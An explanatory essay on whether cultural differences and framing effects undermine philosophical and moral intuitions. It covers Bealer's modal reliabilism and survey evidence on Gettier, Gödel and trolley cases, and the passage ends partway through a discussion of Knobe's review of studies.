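# Do cultural differences and framing effects show that philosophical and moral intuitions are unreliable?

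## Why understanding a concept is supposed to make intuitions reliable

Philosophers say that someone has an intuition when something seems true to them as they think about a case, without their inferring it from anything else. Philosophers often use intuitions to test theories. They describe an imaginary situation, ask whether the person in it knows something or acts wrongly, and count the answer for or against a theory of knowledge or of right action. This method looks unreliable if people have different intuitions about the same case, or if one person's answer changes when the story is reworded. Since the early 2000s, experimental philosophers, who put such cases to ordinary people and tally the answers, have reported both problems. More recently, researchers have found that language models' moral judgments also change with the wording of the prompt.

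How much these findings undermine intuitions depends on why people considered them good evidence. One answer is that reliable intuitions come with understanding a concept. Someone who properly understands the concept of knowledge will, when thinking clearly, mostly be right about which cases are cases of knowledge. The philosopher George Bealer developed an unusually exact version of this answer in a series of papers from 1987 onwards. Its exactness lets us see which part of it a survey could undermine.

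### Seeming, believing and guessing

Suppose a man borrows fifty dollars from a friend and promises to repay her on Friday. On Friday he has the money, but he keeps it because he suspects she has forgotten the loan. As soon as a reader understands these facts, it seems to her that he does something wrong, and she doesn't have to work this out from a theory of promising. Bealer (1999), in *A Theory of the A Priori*, reserves the word "intuition" for conscious episodes of this general sort, in which something seems intellectually to be the case. He compares them with the way things look to the eye.

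The best-known philosophical example concerns knowledge. For a long time, many philosophers held that knowledge is justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples to this theory, and philosophers now call cases of this type Gettier cases. Bealer (1996), in *On the Possibility of Philosophical Knowledge*, adapts one from Alvin Goldman. A traveller has driven for miles past what look like herds of sheep, and she believes that there is a sheep in the pasture beside her. Her belief is justified because nothing seems out of order. The animals she sees are actually white poodles of a breed that looks just like sheep from the road, but her belief is true because, by chance, one real sheep is hidden among them. Yet she doesn't seem to know that there is a sheep in the pasture. If this intuition is right, justified true belief isn't enough for knowledge.

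An intuition in this sense differs from a belief, because either can occur without the other. Bealer's example is a principle of early set theory, that for any condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. He doesn't believe the principle, because it leads to contradictions, but it still seems true to him, much as one line in the Müller-Lyer illusion still looks longer than the other after he has measured both. Intuitions also differ from guesses and hunches. When someone guesses that a coin is hidden in the left hand, it doesn't seem to them to be there.

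Bealer is also concerned only with intuitions that seem necessarily true. People expect a house to fall when someone digs away its foundations, but they can see that it might stay up, so he sets this aside as a "physical intuition". The verdict on the traveller is supposed to qualify because it seems that nobody in her exact position could know.

### Having a concept and understanding it

People can think with a concept they don't fully understand. Tyler Burge's standard example, from 1979, is a patient who believes he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis is a disease of the joints, so nobody can have it there, but the patient clearly still has beliefs about arthritis. In another of Burge's examples, a person doesn't know whether a contract has to be in writing. Bealer calls the first case misunderstanding, because the patient makes an error, and the second incomplete understanding, because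 the person has a gap in their knowledge. He says both people possess the concept nominally, which requires only that they have beliefs, desires or other attitudes that involve it. Someone possesses a concept determinately when they have it without such errors or gaps, and not merely because other people habitually describe their beliefs in those terms.

To explain what determinate possession consists in, and not just what it lacks, Bealer imagines a woman who begins using a new word, "multigon", in her private journal. She applies it to pentagons, octagons and thousand-sided figures, but has never considered whether it applies to triangles or rectangles. Suppose that her word expresses a definite concept, that she possesses it determinately, and that it is one of two: closed straight-sided plane figure, or closed straight-sided plane figure with at least five sides. One day, alert and undistracted,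 she asks herself whether a triangle could be a multigon. Bealer holds that it will seem to her that it could if her concept is the first, and that it could not if her concept is the second. If she had the wrong intuition or none at all, he says, we should conclude that she either didn't possess the concept determinately or wasn't thinking under normal conditions.

The journal is private so that no community of speakers can correct her and no expert knows better than she does what a multigon is. Only her own understanding could settle the matter. Bealer concludes from this and similar cases that having true intuitions, in the right circumstances, is part of understanding a concept. This link between understanding and true intuitions does not require a sixth sense.

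Bealer (2004) concludes in *The Origins of Modal Error* that when a person's intuitions go wrong, she does not fully understand one of the concepts involved, her cognitive conditions are worse than they appeared, or something else is interfering, perhaps something nobody has yet thought of.

### From understanding to truth

Bealer also wants to explain why intuitions count as evidence, and he thinks ordinary reliability is too weak for the job. Imagine a creature that makes guesses about fiendishly hard mathematical questions. Its guesses are always right, because far cleverer beings on a distant planet have worked out the answers and put the guesses into its mind by telepathy. The creature knows nothing about them. Even if a law of nature secures the arrangement, Bealer says, the creature's guess gives it no evidence that the theorem is true. A link to the truth that merely happens to hold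 isn't enough, so for a basic source of evidence, one that borrows its standing from no other source, the link has to hold necessarily. (This argument itself leans on an intuition, about the guessing creature. Bealer accepts that the defence of his view rests on intuitions in the end.)

He calls the resulting view modal reliabilism, where "modal" means having to do with possibility and necessity. On this view, some cognitive conditions are good enough that, necessarily, if someone in them built a theory from her intuitions, the theory would correctly classify most of those intuitions as true or false.

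Every clause there limits the claim. It covers only people in good cognitive conditions, which for Bealer include intelligence, attention, memory and freedom from distraction. It also concerns whole theories. On his account, philosophers collect intuitions, criticise them, build a theory that organises the survivors, test it against further intuitions, and repeat the process until it stabilises. A single intuition may well be false, and the theory may overrule it. Finally, the claim holds only "for the most part", a phrase Bealer takes from Aristotle. He says "most" because some paradoxes may have no solution, and because incomplete understanding of the kind Burge described may spoil a few intuitions even in a good thinker. But he holds that this kind of error could not be the norm.

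Bealer calls a theory's verdict a priori stable if further improvement would leave it unchanged. More precisely, a person settles with a priori stability that a claim is true if two things hold for some level of cognitive conditions and some stock of concepts. First, the theory she builds from her intuitions at that level and with that stock affirms the claim. Second, necessarily, any theory she built from her intuitions at that level or a higher one, with that stock or a larger one, would also affirm it, provided she still understood the claim in the same way. The stock of concepts must be able to grow because the deciding case may involve something she can't yet think about. For example, another of Bealer's invented diarists has a word for certain colours but has never seen grey.

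This lets him define determinate understanding without using the term in its own definition. His first version defines it as the way of understanding for which, necessarily, a claim about what some property is (say, that to be a multigon is to be a closed straight-sided plane figure) is true if and only if it is possible to settle with a priori stability that it is true. This means that stable verdicts are correct and that every such truth can be settled in this way. He then weakens the second half, since no amount of reflection on the concept of water would reveal that water is H2O. He thinks that most central terms of philosophy, including "know", "good" and "ought", are unlike "water" because their meaning does not depend on hidden facts about the surroundings. On his view, reflection can therefore still reach truths about knowledge and goodness.

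### What a survey can reach

Bealer's guarantee concerns possible thinkers, so it doesn't require that a living person has ever been in the conditions described. Filming tired beginners in a café wouldn't refute the claim that a rested grandmaster with plenty of time would never overlook a checkmate in one move. Bealer openly accepts that his own view can't be refuted in this way either. In 1996 he called the idea of an empirical test for the link between intuition and truth "misconceived", and he added that the link would stand even if human beings went on failing for as long as their intellectual culture lasted, because their cognitive conditions might not have been good enough.

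So a survey cannot refute modal reliabilism directly. But modal reliabilism alone gives nobody a reason to trust the verdict about the traveller and the poodles, or the one about the unpaid loan. Bealer needs a further premise, the approximation claim, to get from possible thinkers to actual ones. According to this claim, ordinary people come close to good cognitive conditions in suitably elementary cases, so their intuitions about those cases lead to the truth roughly as an ideal thinker's would. He does not extend the claim to hard questions, where he thinks it plausible that people approach the right conditions only by working together, perhaps over generations. He leaves open whether they will ever come close enough.

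The approximation claim is about actual human beings, so evidence about them bears on it. Bealer says that intuitions are more reliable the more elementary the case, so we might predict that disagreement will shrink as cases get simpler. But he never says which cases are elementary, and he admits in a note that "elementary" and "approximate" are both vague. A defender might call a case elementary only when people agree about it, but then the claim would be empty, and surveys could not count against it. The claim matters only if it covers the cases philosophers actually use, and most of those are about as complicated as the one with the sheep.

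Bealer does make factual claims about how people's intuitions behave. In the 1996 paper he contrasts intuition with tea leaves and tarot, on the grounds that each person's intuitions about concrete cases are largely consistent with one another, other people largely corroborate them, and observation seldom contradicts them. In *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy* (1998), he counts the general agreement of people's elementary intuitions among "the most impressive general facts about human cognition". The claim of consistency is weaker if a group's verdicts depend on which story its members heard first, and the claim of corroboration is weaker if two populations give opposite verdicts. The claim that observation seldom contradicts intuitions is of little help in moral cases, since hardly any observation could contradict the verdict on the unpaid loan.

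He also holds that intuitions resist outside influence better than beliefs do. He says a false appeal to authority can get a person to believe almost anything, at least briefly, but seldom weakens an intuition. To philosophers who say that experience easily reshapes intuitions, he replies that switching from one intuition to its opposite, without a change in how well one understands the concept, is severely limited, at least as conditions for thinking improve. Because these claims are comparative, they are compatible with a modest effect of wording on verdicts, but a large effect would be harder to reconcile with them.

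Bealer knew that psychologists had found many errors in people's judgments, but he did not think they had studied intuition in his sense. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose experiments exposed systematic mistakes in everyday reasoning, and others such as Peter Wason and Richard Nisbett never checked whether their subjects had an intellectual seeming that presented itself as necessary, rather than a guess, a hunch or an unreflective belief. This is a fair criticism of those experiments, and later ones should meet the same standard, since a questionnaire answer may record a guess. But nobody checked for such seemings in the people whose agreement Bealer finds so impressive, and it is hard to see why their agreement should count as evidence if unscreened disagreement does not.

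### The challenge, step by step

With the theory laid out, the case against relying on intuitions can go into numbered steps.

1. If modal reliabilism and the approximation claim are both true, then ordinary people who determinately possess a concept are right about elementary cases involving it often enough for their verdicts to serve as evidence.
2. On many elementary cases people's verdicts conflict on a large scale, either between groups or between presentations that differ in nothing relevant to the question.
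3. The people who gave those verdicts were thinking in conditions about as good as ordinary people are usually in when they consider such cases.
4. They determinately possessed the concept in question, and all of them possessed the same one.
5. Conflicting answers to the same question cannot all be true, so a large share of these verdicts were false.
6. Therefore ordinary people who determinately possess a concept are wrong about elementary cases too often for their verdicts to serve as evidence, and modal reliabilism or the approximation claim has to go.

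Since a survey cannot touch modal reliabilism, the approximation claim is the one under threat.

Much depends on the word "large" in the second step, as two invented examples show. Suppose 70 percent of people say "wrong" when they read a story in one wording and 40 percent say it when they read another, with equal numbers in each group and nothing relevant changed. Overall, 55 percent have said "wrong", so at least 45 percent of the verdicts are false, whichever answer is true. If people were randomly assigned a version, at least about 30 percent would have answered differently had they read the other one. Now suppose the figures are 90 and 85 percent. The guaranteed share of false verdicts drops to one in eight, which is easily compatible with verdicts being true "for the most part". On a yes-or-no question, disagreement alone can never guarantee that more than half the verdicts are false,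 so the challenge will rarely prove that people are mostly wrong. But it can prove that a single verdict from an unscreened person is much weaker evidence than philosophers have assumed.

The argument doesn't require anyone to give up intuitions altogether, and it shouldn't. Bealer argues that a philosopher who admits only experience as evidence undermines her own position, since no experience supports the principle that only experience counts as evidence. The challenger also needs some intuitions, presumably including the one that a change of wording doesn't affect whether an act is wrong.

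Someone who wants to keep trusting intuitions has three ways out.

One reply is to deny the second step and say that the variation is small, either by disputing the numbers or by claiming that much of the conflict is only apparent. Bealer thinks that most apparent conflicts between intuitions disappear when the case is described more fully or the question is put more exactly, and in 2004 he listed under-described cases among the ordinary sources of error. One reader of the loan story may assume that the man's children are hungry, while another assumes that he wants a night out. Their verdicts then concern different situations and don't conflict. This is a good reply where it applies, and experimenters can check whether it does by writing the missing details into the story.

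Another reply is to deny the third step by arguing that the judges were in poor conditions, perhaps because they were skimming, tired, or paid by the questionnaire. Bealer's theory allows this reply, but the poor conditions must be peculiar to the survey. If an attentive adult reading a short paragraph in a quiet room still counts as being in poor conditions, then ordinary people do not come close to good conditions even for simple cases, and the reply contradicts the approximation claim it was meant to defend. Some defenders then appeal to the intuitions of trained philosophers instead, which helps only if those intuitions are in fact steadier.

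The remaining response is to deny the fourth step. Perhaps some of the judges only partly understood the concept, like Burge's patient, or perhaps the two sides were applying different concepts and never disagreed. Bealer describes several kinds of partial understanding. He allows that determinate possession may come in degrees. He also describes temporary lapses, in which someone who generally understands a concept well enough briefly fails to, but can recover by reflecting further. An answer that changes with the wording might result from such a lapse.

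The last two replies are always available, because Bealer's theory supplies them whenever an intuition turns out false. They carry weight only when there is some sign of inattention or misunderstanding apart from the disputed verdict. Otherwise the defender is inferring from the wrong answer that the person was unfit to judge, and no result could count against the approximation claim. The reply about concepts has another problem, because the theory supports the intuitions people have now only if they now determinately possess the concepts concerned. A Harvard seminar handout, *A Rationalist Account of Intuitions (Pt. 2)* (2007), points this out using the example of moral permissibility.

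Bealer was more cautious about moral concepts than his general theory might suggest. In a note to the 1996 paper, he doubts that people have genuine intuitions about flat moral claims, as opposed to claims about what is morally possible, so the verdict on the unpaid loan may not count as an intuition in his sense. He then supposes, for the sake of argument, that there is real and widespread moral conflict. He says that whether thinkers better placed than human beings could resolve it would depend on whether there are genuine evaluative concepts and whether anyone can possess them determinately, and he finds neither answer obvious. If need be, he writes, one could answer no to either question and keep the rest of the theory. His account of logic, mathematics and knowledge would then be unchanged, but moral intuitions would need some other support. Three years after that paper, he included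 goodness in a list of concepts that it is at least possible to possess determinately.

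## Surveys on knowledge and reference across cultures

The case against relying on intuitions depends on evidence that people's verdicts on elementary cases conflict. In 2001 the philosophers Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich thought they had found some. They suspected that philosophers who write about what "we" would say are describing the habits of their own culture. Psychologists had recently reported that East Asians tend to classify things by overall similarity, while Americans of European descent pay more attention to causes. A Gettier case closely resembles ordinary knowledge and differs mainly in how the belief comes to be true, so the philosophers expected East Asians to be more willing to call it knowledge.

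### The car case

They tested this on undergraduates at Rutgers University in New Jersey. In their story, Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for years, so Bob thinks she drives an American car. He doesn't know that her Buick was stolen or that she now has a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to decide whether Bob "really knows" or "only believes" that Jill drives an American car. The standard answer among philosophers is that he only believes it, because his evidence concerns a car she no longer has.

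Of the 66 students of European descent, 49 (74 percent) gave the standard answer. Only 10 of the 23 East Asian students did (43 percent), and the other 13 said that Bob really knows. The researchers had made no prediction about Rutgers students whose families come from India, Pakistan or Bangladesh, but 14 of the 23 who answered (61 percent) said that Bob really knows. If the groups had thought alike, gaps this large would turn up by chance less than once in a hundred surveys.

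To check whether some students took "really knows" to mean "feels sure", the researchers told them about a man who gets a special feeling before some coin flips. He is right about half the time, and this time he is right. Hardly anyone in any group said that he knew how the coin would land, so the students weren't treating every confident true belief as knowledge.

In another story, a falling rock rewires a man's brain so that he always judges the temperature correctly, but he is unaware of this ability. About 32 percent of the Western students and 12 percent of the East Asians said that he knows the temperature. Despite this noticeable gap, most people in both groups denied that he knows, so a philosopher who went by majorities would reach the same theory from either group. In the car case, the majorities in the two groups gave opposite answers, which is why that result became famous.

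### Repeating the survey

The obvious weakness was the small sample of 23 East Asian students. Jennifer Nagel, working in Canada, and Hamid Seyedsayamdost, working mainly in Britain, both tested the car case on new groups, and in each study most East Asians gave the standard answer. But both also changed the procedure. Nagel's participants read sixteen other stories first and could answer "unclear". Seyedsayamdost collected some answers online, and in one data set he replaced the American cars with Japanese ones.

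Kim and Yuan, in *No Cross-Cultural Differences in Gettier Car Case Intuition*, therefore stayed as close to the original as they could. They used the same wording and the same two answers, and they surveyed students in person at Yale, another university in the north-eastern United States. Among the 82 East Asian students, 85.4 percent gave the standard answer, "only believes", as did 86.2 percent of the 58 white students. The two groups were about equally confident. The objection that East Asians at Yale have absorbed Western habits of thought would also apply to the Rutgers students. Among the East Asian students at Yale, 87 percent of those who had grown up speaking English gave the standard answer, as did 84 percent of those who hadn't.

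The 2001 result is hard to put down to chance, even though the sample was small. Among the Western students at Rutgers, 26 percent said "really knows." If their East Asian classmates had been no more likely to say it, 13 or more of the 23 would have done so in only about one survey in five hundred. The researchers tried several stories on several groups, which gave them more chances of a fluke, but the South Asian students tended to answer the same way. Something else may have differed in those classrooms. The later studies don't reveal what it was, but they do show that nobody should treat the 23 students as representative of East Asians in general.

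Kim and Yuan made no comparison with South Asians. The philosopher John Turri later gave one of the 2001 stories to 27 people in India, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. He revealed the story in stages instead of all at once, and 85 percent denied that the character had knowledge, far more than the 39 percent at Rutgers. But Turri had changed both the people and the presentation, so we can't tell from his result which change mattered.

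### Asking in other languages

All of these surveys were in English, and all participants except Turri's lived in the United States, Canada or Britain. Such surveys can at most compare people of different descent who share a country and a language. The word "know" might also be part of the problem, since philosophers have based their conclusions about knowledge mostly on what speakers of English and a few other languages would say.

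In *Gettier Across Cultures* (2015), Machery, Stich and colleagues questioned 521 people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan, using English, Portuguese, Bengali and Japanese. Stich had also co-written the 2001 paper. In the main story, Paul's wife, Mary Jones, is late home, so he rings the local hospitals. One tells him it has admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash, and he rushes out to see her. The patient is a different Mary Jones, but his wife has had a heart attack and is in another hospital. Paul is right that his wife is in hospital, but only by coincidence. Participants also judged a second Gettier case, along with a clear case of knowledge, in which a man looks at a red table in good light, and a case of reasonable but false belief.

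After each story, the researchers asked about knowledge in two ways. The plain question was whether the character knows. The longer question offered a choice between saying that she knows and that she feels as if she knows but doesn't actually know. The researchers added the longer question because people sometimes use "know" from a character's point of view. For example, someone might say "she just knew he would come back" even though he never did.

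On the longer question, between 65 and 95 percent of people in every country denied that the characters in the Gettier cases knew, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. On the plain question, roughly two thirds of the Bengali speakers said that the characters knew, while most people in the other three countries said that they didn't.

Machery and colleagues attribute this to translation. Bengali speakers sometimes use *jáná*, the usual word for "know", without distinguishing knowing from believing, so a yes to the plain question may not mean what it does in English. This is plausible, though they offered the explanation after seeing the answers. Even on the plain question, about a third of the Bengali speakers denied knowledge in the Gettier cases, compared with fewer than one in forty in the clear case of knowledge. So at least some of them drew a distinction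 that "justified true belief" doesn't capture.

The longer question may push people somewhat towards the philosophers' answer, because it introduces the idea of merely seeming to know. But the wording alone can't explain the difference between the stories, since the same question followed the story about the red table, and people in all four countries were far more willing to say that the man in that story knew.

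The small samples are a more serious problem. After the researchers had removed people who misread the stories or thought that a character's belief was unjustified, 245 people remained. (A story isn't a Gettier case for a reader who thinks the belief is unjustified. When the researchers put these people back in, the Bengali speakers still differed from the others on the plain question.) The Brazilian sample was 37 people from a law school in Rio de Janeiro, four fifths of them women, and the Indian sample was 40 people from three universities. The Americans were paid to answer online, while everyone else volunteered and filled in a paper form. With groups this small, the study would often miss a real difference of fifteen percentage points, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the four countries are alike.

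Machery, Stich and colleagues (2017) reported a later and much larger survey in *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*. They took the hospital story to 24 sites in 23 countries and 17 languages, recruiting 2,838 people and analysing the answers of 2,230. On the longer question, at 23 of the 24 sites, a clear majority, usually between 70 and 90 percent, denied that Paul knew. The only exception was a group of just 21 Bedouins in Israel. Among the Nasa, an indigenous people in Colombia, three quarters denied it.

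The plain question again gave messier results. In their discussion, Machery and colleagues list eight places where a clear majority denied that Paul knew and five where a clear majority did not. (Their results section counts eleven clear majorities, not thirteen.) The eight include China, South Korea, Britain and the United States, and the five include France, Italy, Iran and Lebanon. If East Asians and Westerners had different concepts of knowledge, as the 2001 result suggested, one would not expect the Chinese and Korean participants to side with the British and American ones while the French and Italians disagreed.

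Unlike the earlier study, the 24-site survey had no clear case of knowledge with which to compare the answers, because its other stories had nothing to do with knowledge. We therefore can't tell how many people at a given site would have picked "did not actually know" whatever story they read. The researchers did check whether guessing mattered by repeating the analysis with only those people who said they were more than 66 percent sure of their answer, and they got much the same results. This partly answers Bealer's complaint that a questionnaire may record guesses, though someone can be sure of an answer without its having seemed necessarily true to them.

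These surveys remove the best-known evidence that people in different cultures disagree about Gettier cases, but they don't show that everyone has the same concept of knowledge. As Machery and colleagues pointed out in 2015, people might all think knowledge requires more than justified true belief and still differ about what else it requires. They would then agree about Paul's case but disagree about some other case.

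### Changing the story

The choice of story makes a difference. In 2015 Turri and two colleagues published an experiment about a man called Darrel, who correctly identifies an animal's species. He doesn't realise that it is the only one of its kind among many animals of a nearly identical species. He would have misidentified any of the others. People credited Darrel with knowledge about as often as they did in a version without the lookalikes.

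Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the comparison with 4,724 people in 19 regions of the world. They used Darrel's story and two others, and had each person judge both ordinary and Gettier-type cases. On average across the stories, participants were 1.86 times more likely to credit a character with knowledge in an ordinary case than in a Gettier-type one. The effect varied between stories and was smallest for Darrel's, where it was about as small as in the original experiment. Hall and colleagues suggest that features with no bearing on knowledge, such as what the character is like, may be affecting people's answers.

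Bealer's approximation claim covers elementary cases, and philosophers tend to speak of Gettier cases as if they were all of one kind. Turri has written that the share of people who credit the character with knowledge ranges from under 20 percent to over 80 percent, depending on the case, although Hall and colleagues remark that the sources of those figures are unclear. If those figures are right, people's judgments about knowledge are less steady than the hospital story suggests. Agreement across countries about one well-chosen story therefore doesn't show that people would agree about other Gettier cases.

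### Whom does a name refer to?

The other famous cross-cultural result concerns names. Suppose that John has learned only one thing about Kurt Gödel, that he proved a theorem called the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose also that a man called Schmidt actually proved it, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and published it as his own. When John uses the name "Gödel", is he talking about the man who proved the theorem or the man who stole it?

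The philosopher Saul Kripke invented this case (the real Gödel was not a thief) and thought it obvious that John is talking about the thief. Kripke's judgment counts against the theory that a name refers to whoever fits the description speakers associate with it, because the man who fits John's description is Schmidt. Kripke thought that a name gets its reference from its history, as it passes from one speaker to the next, and John's use of "Gödel" traces back to the man who was given that name.

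In 2004 Edouard Machery, Ron Mallon, Nichols and Stich reported that students in the United States were more likely to agree with Kripke than students in Hong Kong, who more often said that John was talking about the man who proved the theorem. This finding has held up better than the one about the car. When Machery and colleagues gave up the claim that Gettier verdicts differ between cultures, they called the evidence for differences over the Gödel case "robust" and cited six papers published between 2004 and 2015. Machery was an author of four of these, so they aren't six independent confirmations. But he and Stich had just published evidence against the 2001 result, which Stich had helped to produce, so it is harder to accuse them of simply defending their earlier work.

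Some critics say that the question about John is ambiguous, so the two groups may not have been answering the same question. If the difference is real, it is awkward for philosophers who defend Kripke's theory by appealing to whom "we" take the name "Gödel" to refer to. It is less of a threat to intuitions about knowledge or morality. What a name refers to depends at least partly on how people use it, so it wouldn't be very surprising if this varied from place to place. Few people would say that whether Paul knows where his wife is depends on local custom.

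### Men and women

Around 2010, it looked as though men and women might disagree too. Buckwalter and Stich (2010), in *Gender and Philosophical Intuition*, described results that the psychologists Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman had obtained from students in Canada. In one story, Peter leaves his watch and a book on a table. While he is in the shower, a burglar takes the watch and replaces it with a cheap plastic one. When asked whether Peter really knows that there is a watch on the table, 41 percent of the men and 71 percent of the women said that he does. In a similar story about a woman, the figures were 36 and 75 percent. When the question was about the book, which the burglar hadn't touched, the difference between men and women disappeared.

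Buckwalter and Stich also found gender gaps on other subjects. One researcher had asked people to imagine a computer that perfectly predicts everything that happens from the laws of physics, and asked whether a person in that world is free to choose whether to murder someone. About 63 percent of the women and 35 percent of the men said yes. Buckwalter and Stich suggested that differences like these might partly explain why so few women become professional philosophers, but said they had no direct evidence for this.

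Buckwalter and Stich wrote to colleagues to ask whether they knew of any gender differences, and got some of them to reanalyse old data. They also ran new studies of their own. A search like this tends to turn up differences, because researchers who have noticed one have something to send. Their own paper already gave reason for caution. Starmans and Friedman had also questioned people in public places in New York, where about half of the men and half of the women said that the character knew.

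Later studies did not find the difference between men and women over Gettier cases. Toni Adleberg, Morgan Thompson and Eddy Nahmias found no such gap among 136 people, and Seyedsayamdost found none in three samples of between 78 and 137. A sample of 136, about the size of the original one, would probably have shown a gap of thirty points but could easily have missed one of ten. The 24-site survey, with more than 2,000 people, was much better able to detect a small gap, and Machery and colleagues found none on either of their questions about Paul. They didn't use the story about the watch, so something about that story may have divided male and female students at one Canadian university. But the original result is now very weak evidence that men and women in general have different intuitions about knowledge.

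### Disagreement inside a group

Most of this research compares one group's average with another's. But disagreement within a group challenges the reliability of intuitions as much as disagreement between groups does. In the original Rutgers survey, about a quarter of the Western students disagreed with the other Western students about Bob.

Knobe (2021), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, makes this point with a large cross-cultural survey about free will. Participants read about a universe in which earlier events determine everything that happens, then said whether anyone in it could have free will. 47 percent said yes and 53 percent said no, so about half were wrong if they were all answering the same question. If the split were roughly the same in every country, a cross-cultural study would find no difference, yet a single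 person's answer would be almost worthless as evidence.

The same reasoning applies to Paul's case. If the philosophers' answer is correct, then at most sites between 10 and 30 percent of people got the longer question wrong, which is compatible with Bealer's claim that intuitions are true "for the most part". But if the plain question meant the same thing to them as the longer one, the error rate on it was much higher, and at a few sites most people were wrong. A defender of intuitions therefore needs the explanation about loose uses of "know" to be correct. The same people answered both questions about the same story, so if that explanation is wrong, many of those who said first that Paul knew and then that he didn't must have contradicted themselves within a few minutes.

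Participants in the 24-site survey also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. People with the top score were more likely than those with the bottom score to deny that Paul knew, and on the longer question their odds of denying it were 2.7 times as high. If 70 percent of the lowest scorers denied it, for example, about 86 percent of the highest scorers would. This is roughly what a follower of Bealer would hope for, since it suggests that people agree more as they think more carefully. But earlier studies found no such effect of reflection, and a puzzle score may partly measure schooling or familiarity with tests.

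Personality also made a difference, though it is harder to see why it should. People who described themselves as conscientious were less likely to give the philosophers' answer. Machery and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with a hypothetical example in which 80 percent of the least conscientious people deny that Paul knows, but only about 60 percent of the most conscientious do. It would be strange to say that being organised and self-disciplined makes someone worse at recognising knowledge. They argue that if we have no reason to trust one kind of person over the other, we should suspend judgment. That seems too strong here, because in their own example most people of both kinds give the same answer. The argument would be stronger for a case in which the majorities differed.

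## Surveys on moral cases, and the dispute over how much people differ

In the large survey about Paul and his missing wife, a clear majority at nearly every site gave the philosophers' answer to the longer question. People divide much more evenly on the best-known moral cases, called trolley cases after the runaway vehicle in most of them.

In the switch case, a trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can throw a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, the bystander is on a bridge over the track, next to a very large man. If the bystander pushes him off, the man's body will stop the trolley and save the five, but the man will die. In both cases, acting kills one person and saves five, yet many people who would throw the switch wouldn't push the man.

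The death on the side track is only a side effect, since the five would be just as safe if that track were empty. On the bridge, the bystander uses the man's body to stop the trolley. If that difference is what makes pushing him wrong, then a moral theory based only on the number of deaths is mistaken. But pushing someone is also more violent than throwing a switch, and people may be reacting to the violence. A third case, the loop, helps to separate the two explanations. The side track curves back towards the five, and the trolley would still kill them if it weren't stopped by the body of the one person on that track. The bystander needs that person's body, as on the bridge, but never touches him.

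### Forty-two countries

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, reported how 70,000 people answered all three cases on the Moral Machine, a website the researchers had built mainly to study the ethics of self-driving cars. Visitors saw the cases in random order, with pictures of the two possible outcomes, and answered the question "What should the man in blue do?" The researchers kept only people who answered all three cases, and only countries with at least 200 such people.

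Averaged across countries, 81 percent said the man should throw the switch in the switch case, 72 percent said he should in the loop case, and 51 percent said he should push the large man. The order was the same in all 42 countries. An earlier project in 19 countries had found two where people were slightly more willing to act in the loop case than in the switch case. But those two countries typically supplied only about 39 answers per case, so chance could easily explain the result.

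The participants were volunteers who had come across a popular website. About 20,000 of them filled in a demographic questionnaire. Of these, 75 percent were men, 75 percent were younger than 32, and 73 percent had a college education. Young graduates from different countries who enjoy the same website may be more alike than the general populations of those countries, so the survey could understate the differences between countries.

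The sample was young, which may also have raised the figure for the footbridge. Ivar Hannikainen, Edouard Machery and Fiery Cushman reported in 2018 that acceptance of sacrifice in cases like this one had risen steadily over recent decades. According to Awad and colleagues, it reached about 45 to 60 percent among people born after 1990. So a philosopher who says what "we" think about the footbridge may be reporting only the view of her own generation and culture. A defender of intuitions could call the change moral progress, but she would need evidence other than the verdict itself that younger people think about the case more clearly.

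Visitors also had to choose between pushing and standing still, even if they thought either was permissible. Two people with this view could choose differently without disagreeing, so visitors may disagree less about the footbridge case than their answers suggest.

### Where countries differ

Every country ranked the cases in the same order, but the share of people who accepted each sacrifice varied a good deal between countries. Before the Moral Machine study, Henrik Ahlenius and Torbjörn Tännsjö had surveyed random samples of 1,000 people in each of the United States, Russia and China. In all three cases, the Chinese participants were less willing than the others to sacrifice one person. Awad and colleagues also found Chinese and Japanese participants much less willing than Americans. But they noted that the United States is among the most willing Western countries, and that China and Japan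 are among the least willing Asian ones. Researchers who compared only these countries probably exaggerated the gap between East and West. Asian countries also differ widely from one another.

The footbridge case seems to depend most on culture. Small samples make countries look different by chance, and these differences should shrink as the samples grow. Differences in the gap between the switch and loop cases did shrink, and the gap was about the same in all the countries with many participants. But for the gap between the loop and footbridge cases, the countries with larger samples differed more from one another, so chance is a poor explanation for those differences.

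Awad and colleagues suggest relational mobility as a cause, meaning how easily people in a society can make new friends and leave old ones behind. Across the 23 countries with data on it, people were more willing to sacrifice one person where relational mobility was higher. The correlation was 0.67 for the switch case and 0.64 for the footbridge case, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The link remained when the researchers allowed for national income, religiosity and individualism.

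Their explanation starts from earlier experiments in Western countries, in which people trusted someone less if he or she approved of sacrificing one person to save several. Where lost friends are hard to replace, people have more reason to avoid a view that makes others distrust them. Awad and colleagues allow that this pressure might only stop people from expressing the view, in which case the survey is little evidence of their intuitions. They also allow that it might make the idea unthinkable. The intuitions themselves would then differ, but the cause would have no obvious connection with whether pushing the man is wrong.

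A popular website reaches few people in small farming or foraging communities, but other researchers have visited them. In a 2021 study of 215 people, Jeffrey Winking and Jeremy Koster reported that a horticultural population in Nicaragua readily accepted sacrificing one person in trolley cases. Most people think that harming someone by accident is less bad than doing it on purpose, but Awad and colleagues, drawing on work by Clark Barrett and others, say that the importance of this distinction varies between cultures and that it disappears in some small-scale societies.

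This finding could be worse for Bealer's approximation claim than the trolley results. Few people would call the footbridge an easy case, but the difference between an accident and a deliberate injury seems among the most basic in morality. The finding counts against the claim, though, only if people in those societies were judging how wrong the act was. They may instead have been thinking about what the offender owes the victim, and courts elsewhere sometimes make people pay for accidental harm too.

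### Two lists of studies

One can emphasise either the shared ranking in these results or the different levels of approval. Joshua Knobe emphasised the shared patterns. In his 2019 paper *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences*, he argued that a few early studies had misled philosophers, who kept debating what followed from differences between groups even as researchers repeatedly found that odd patterns in one group's intuitions also appeared in others. He supported this with 30 studies by 91 researchers, with 12,696 participants in total.

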